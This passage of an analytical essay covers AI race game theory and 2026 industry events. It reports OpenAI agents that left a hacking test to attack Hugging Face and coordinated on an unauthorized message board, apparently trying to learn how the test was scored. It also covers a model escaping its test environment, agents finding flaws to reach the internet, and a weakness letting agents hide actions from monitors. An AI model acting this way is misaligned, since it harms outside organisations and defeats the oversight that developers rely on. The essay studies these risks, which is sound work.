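So the careful developer must both take the lead and use it to stop the careless one or make it more careful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner explained how the United States could do this. It would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive attack, and then either frighten China into accepting its rules or disarm it with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

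Racing can also change the odds, because a rival that sees a race under way is more likely to join it and to hurry. Rendall and colleagues think China's public conduct doesn't look like a race to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who traces the narrative of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations linked to the United States. Alibaba's announcement is some evidence to the contrary, although a company's plans are not a government's. If Rendall and colleagues are even partly right, the belief that China will build a superintelligence anyway could help to make that happen.

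The reply is weaker among companies in one country, because a government can impose the same rules on all of them, but nobody has that power over states.

The reply resembles the case for retaliating after a nuclear attack, since in both cases the other side does its harm whatever one chooses. The reply is the stronger argument, because a careful developer that acts early enough might prevent a careless one's disaster, whereas retaliation saves none of the dead and its smoke adds to the damage. But a country that retaliates knows that an attack has happened, while an AI developer has only a forecast. The developer is more like a government that strikes first in a crisis because it expects war anyway, and two governments that reason this way can start a war that neither wanted. Racing would be closer to retaliation if a rival's superintelligence had already escaped control. Hurrying to finish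 a second one would then make sense only if it could contain the first, which a system built in a hurry is unlikely to do.

Some people reject the comparison with deterrence altogether. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a winner-takes-all race in which governments consider the loss of sovereignty worse than shared destruction, so the prospect of destruction doesn't deter them. Some officials may well think this way, but this is a judgement about values, and governments that have learned more about the danger could judge differently.

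### The developer that is more afraid

A competitor that alone believes AI might be misaligned is at a disadvantage, much as strategists feared a country that alone believed in nuclear winter would be. In one case that Roussel and colleagues model, the front-runner pauses to make its system safe because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

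A simplified version of their numbers shows how much the laggard would have to fear a catastrophe to stop racing. Count a safe win as 1, losing the race as 0 and a catastrophe as −*C*. If the laggard races and overtakes, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is better than losing if *C* is below about 5.7. A laggard that thinks a catastrophe is only five times as bad as victory is good will race, however small its chance of overtaking, because the front-runner's caution means that failing to overtake carries no risk of catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead, the laggard stops racing once *C* passes about 3.7. A front-runner could therefore make its rival less tempted to cut corners by offering it a share of the benefits.

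In Armstrong and colleagues' model, how much a developer's fear of disaster handicaps it depends on how much it minds losing. Suppose one of the two teams that had settled at a safety level of 0.5 raises its level to 0.9 because it is more worried. Its chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent, and its chance of building a safe AI itself falls from 25 to 16 per cent. The overall chance of disaster falls only from 50 to 43 per cent. The team is worse off if it can't bear its rival's success, but better off if it doesn't mind who succeeds as long as the AI is safe, because the chance of a good outcome for everybody has risen from 50 to 57 per cent.

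A government that feared nuclear winter lost credibility only if its rival knew about the fear, so it could keep quiet. A developer that fears misalignment, however, loses time whether or not anybody knows why, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet. It also has a strong reason to spread the fear, because a careless rival might kill it. Its rivals have an equally strong reason to be suspicious, since a warning that persuades them to slow down also helps the developer that gives it. American analysts gave Soviet statements about nuclear winter little weight for this sort of reason.

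Sharing the results of safety research would be more convincing than a warning. Rendall and colleagues note that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, and they compare such sharing to the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The United States did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A safety method that barely slows development would also reduce the careful developer's disadvantage, since its rivals could adopt it without falling behind.

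A slow or expensive method would spread less easily, and the outcome would then depend on the least cautious developer. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that five developers could each build a superintelligence that is unsafe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 per cent. They could reduce this risk by agreeing that nobody goes ahead until the others have checked the work.

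## How AI companies and governments responded to the danger in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, both held back work on their models and gave safety as the reason, even though rivals were close behind. They were reacting to break-ins by systems much weaker than a superintelligence and to forecasts of what stronger systems might do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

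In July OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. The agents went beyond the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

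The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but according to its own report, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On a smaller scale, Anthropic's models breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July.

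The argument that racing endangers the racer depends on a system that pursues the wrong goals, escapes its builder's control and then harms the builder too. The July attack is good evidence that a system can pursue goals its developers would reject. It is weaker evidence about control, because OpenAI was slow to notice its agents but could still stop them. It provides almost no evidence about harm to the builder, because the victims were other organisations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also conceded that the attack hurt nobody and did very little economic damage.

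### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Five months before the attack, Anthropic had given up a promise to stop alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, in words that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy:

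- Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in federal politics.
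- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that more capable models would need. A RAND report said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Competition was also among the reasons given, but a reduction in the danger was not. Firstpost quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition", and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

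Anthropic also argued that falling behind would itself be bad for safety, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. This familiar argument, that somebody careful should stay in front, gives the company that most fears the technology a reason to keep building it. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

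The change was smaller in practice than the headlines suggested. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The company said it had put the relevant safeguards in place when a model came close to a threshold, without waiting for proof. This was a better response to uncertainty than the Pentagon's in 1985. But a demanding standard for protecting models from theft became a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic did not have to meet alone.

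In June Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). It suggested the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, since they had also depended on each side being able to check the other. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that this was a genuine call to slow down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical engineer's blog Tech Trenches, called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse.

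The condition is reasonable if one developer's pause would leave the others free to cause the same disaster. It also requires nothing of the company until the others agree, so the important questions are whether the company does anything to bring agreement closer and what it does in the meantime.

### Short pauses without waiting for rivals

Both companies did hold back alone later in the year, for periods of days or weeks.

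| Step | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope |
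| Anthropic delayed the first training stage of its next model | November to January | Better protection against theft, and better alignment |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused training in August. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. In September a research model reached the internet through a configuration error, and OpenAI paused training again, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During this pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut off internet access before it resumed training.

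OpenAI said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. In an earlier review, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a different weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

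According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model protects the public from harm that customers or the model itself might cause after release. But the July attack and the September escape both happened inside the company, during testing and training, so the training pauses addressed the new danger more directly than shelving the release did.

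Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's delay of its next model was not prompted by an accident. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The delay's main aims were to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. It was to last at least six weeks, and longer if this work was unfinished. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

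These reasons combine public benefit with the companies' own interests. Better alignment protects everybody, including the developer. A stolen model could harm the public, but Anthropic would also lose its most valuable property. OpenAI's pauses concerned control of its own systems, though most of the organisations harmed when it lost control were outside the company. Neither company gave legal exposure as its motive, but the law did affect what Anthropic disclosed. Its prospectus of 26 October, written for investors before it sold shares, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and listed as a risk that safety work could slow its progress relative to competitors.

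### How much the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, the delay uses up 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China, and might use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The delay therefore hurt developers mainly in the race between American companies, and competition with China is a poor reason to refuse a delay of that length.

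The delay also slowed a company that was speeding up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, which it doesn't, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as fast over the year as it did the year before.

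Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches noted that some of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the newly listed stock that day. Its writer added that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could check the new one, and that the company's products had kept arriving on schedule. He still believed the company had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

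A larger sacrifice attracted less notice. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company began holding the model back in the same month it dropped its pledge to pause, which shows that a developer may do more, as well as less, than it promises in writing.

The earlier formula for an AI builder, (1 − *q*)*G* − *qS*, helps explain why a company might slow down alone but refuse to stop. With the invented values of 10 for the prize (*G*) and 50 for the harm of losing control (*S*), lowering the probability of losing control (*q*) by one percentage point is worth 0.6, or 6 per cent of the prize. A short delay that lowers *q* by that much is worthwhile if the company loses less than 0.6 by waiting. Stopping gives up the whole prize, and racing remains worthwhile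 until *q* reaches about 17 per cent. The calculation assumes that nobody more careless takes the lead during the delay, which is more plausible for six weeks than for two years.

### The call to slow down together

The companies wanted others to join them in any longer slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons to slow down for longer. AI systems were increasingly building their own successors, so progress might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also thought a swarm as misaligned as July's but more capable could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

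That worry is a forecast, and Amodei gave no calculation for it. The July attack shows the misalignment but not the capability. Even the disaster he described would fall far short of the human extinction that some critics of the race expect, though it would be an enormous economic loss for everyone, including the company responsible.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. The rest required rivals or governments to act, partly because some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging", presumably because competition rules limit what rivals may agree to.

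Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities from the public would not have prevented the July attack, which came from agents in an internal test.

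In November Amodei rejected a full halt, calling stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believed that developers could build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he wrote, "we would stop". OpenAI published a similar statement the same day. According to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

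These promises are the closest either company came to arguing that developers who race to build AI endanger themselves, since "humanity" includes the people who build it. Both promises depend on the developer's judgement of its own work. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked how Anthropic would find out that it could not build AI safely, and found no answer in Amodei's essay. He also wanted Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Without that answer, readers can't tell whether China is Amodei's real objection to a pause or only one of several.

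Amodei objects to describing AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risk very small by training and testing models carefully and being willing to hold them back. This is a fair objection to treating *q* as a constant, but it also gives every developer a reason to trust itself more than its rivals.

### Checking what rivals are doing

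OpenAI complained in its November statement that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety improved. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first test would mainly be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

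They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure of the next word as if choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI decided to publish its progress on this measure. Rivals could then see whether OpenAI was keeping to a limit, but also how far ahead it was. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing how far ahead a rival is makes disaster more likely.

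Outside evaluators avoid much of this difficulty because they can report on a company's safety practices without publishing its capabilities. The arrangement had begun by November, and METR's work at both companies had already produced findings that neither would have been eager to announce. But according to thezvi, the companies did not provide the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

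Anthropic also began an experiment in which it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research was exempt, and the company would decide for itself which research counted as safety and which as capability. Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading American developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a law would remove the disadvantage of being the only company to wait, at least within the United States.

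### What governments did

President Trump refused to slow development. His reason, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was that "whoever wins AI wins". This argument from competition leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of what it has built. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That day he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

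China's official response to Amodei's proposal was hostile. Alberto reports that Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The suspicion had some basis, because Amodei was a competitor asking China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

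The United States and China agreed to more modest measures after Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, which the Chinese statement called simply an AI dialogue. The channel makes sense if each government thinks an accident with the other's AI systems could reach its own territory. It does not commit either government to build AI more slowly.

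Governments responded to the danger from AI much as nuclear states had responded to nuclear winter, which is not known to have changed any state's war plans. The AI companies did change their plans a little. They had watched their own systems misbehave, while nuclear planners had only calculations about fires that nobody could test. A delay of some weeks is also far easier to reverse than scrapping thousands of warheads, and the companies' decisions did not directly put a state's security at stake.

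American policy may change. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a model's training as well as its release if they judged the risk unacceptable. It would bind Anthropic's American rivals but leave the regulation of Chinese developers to their own government.
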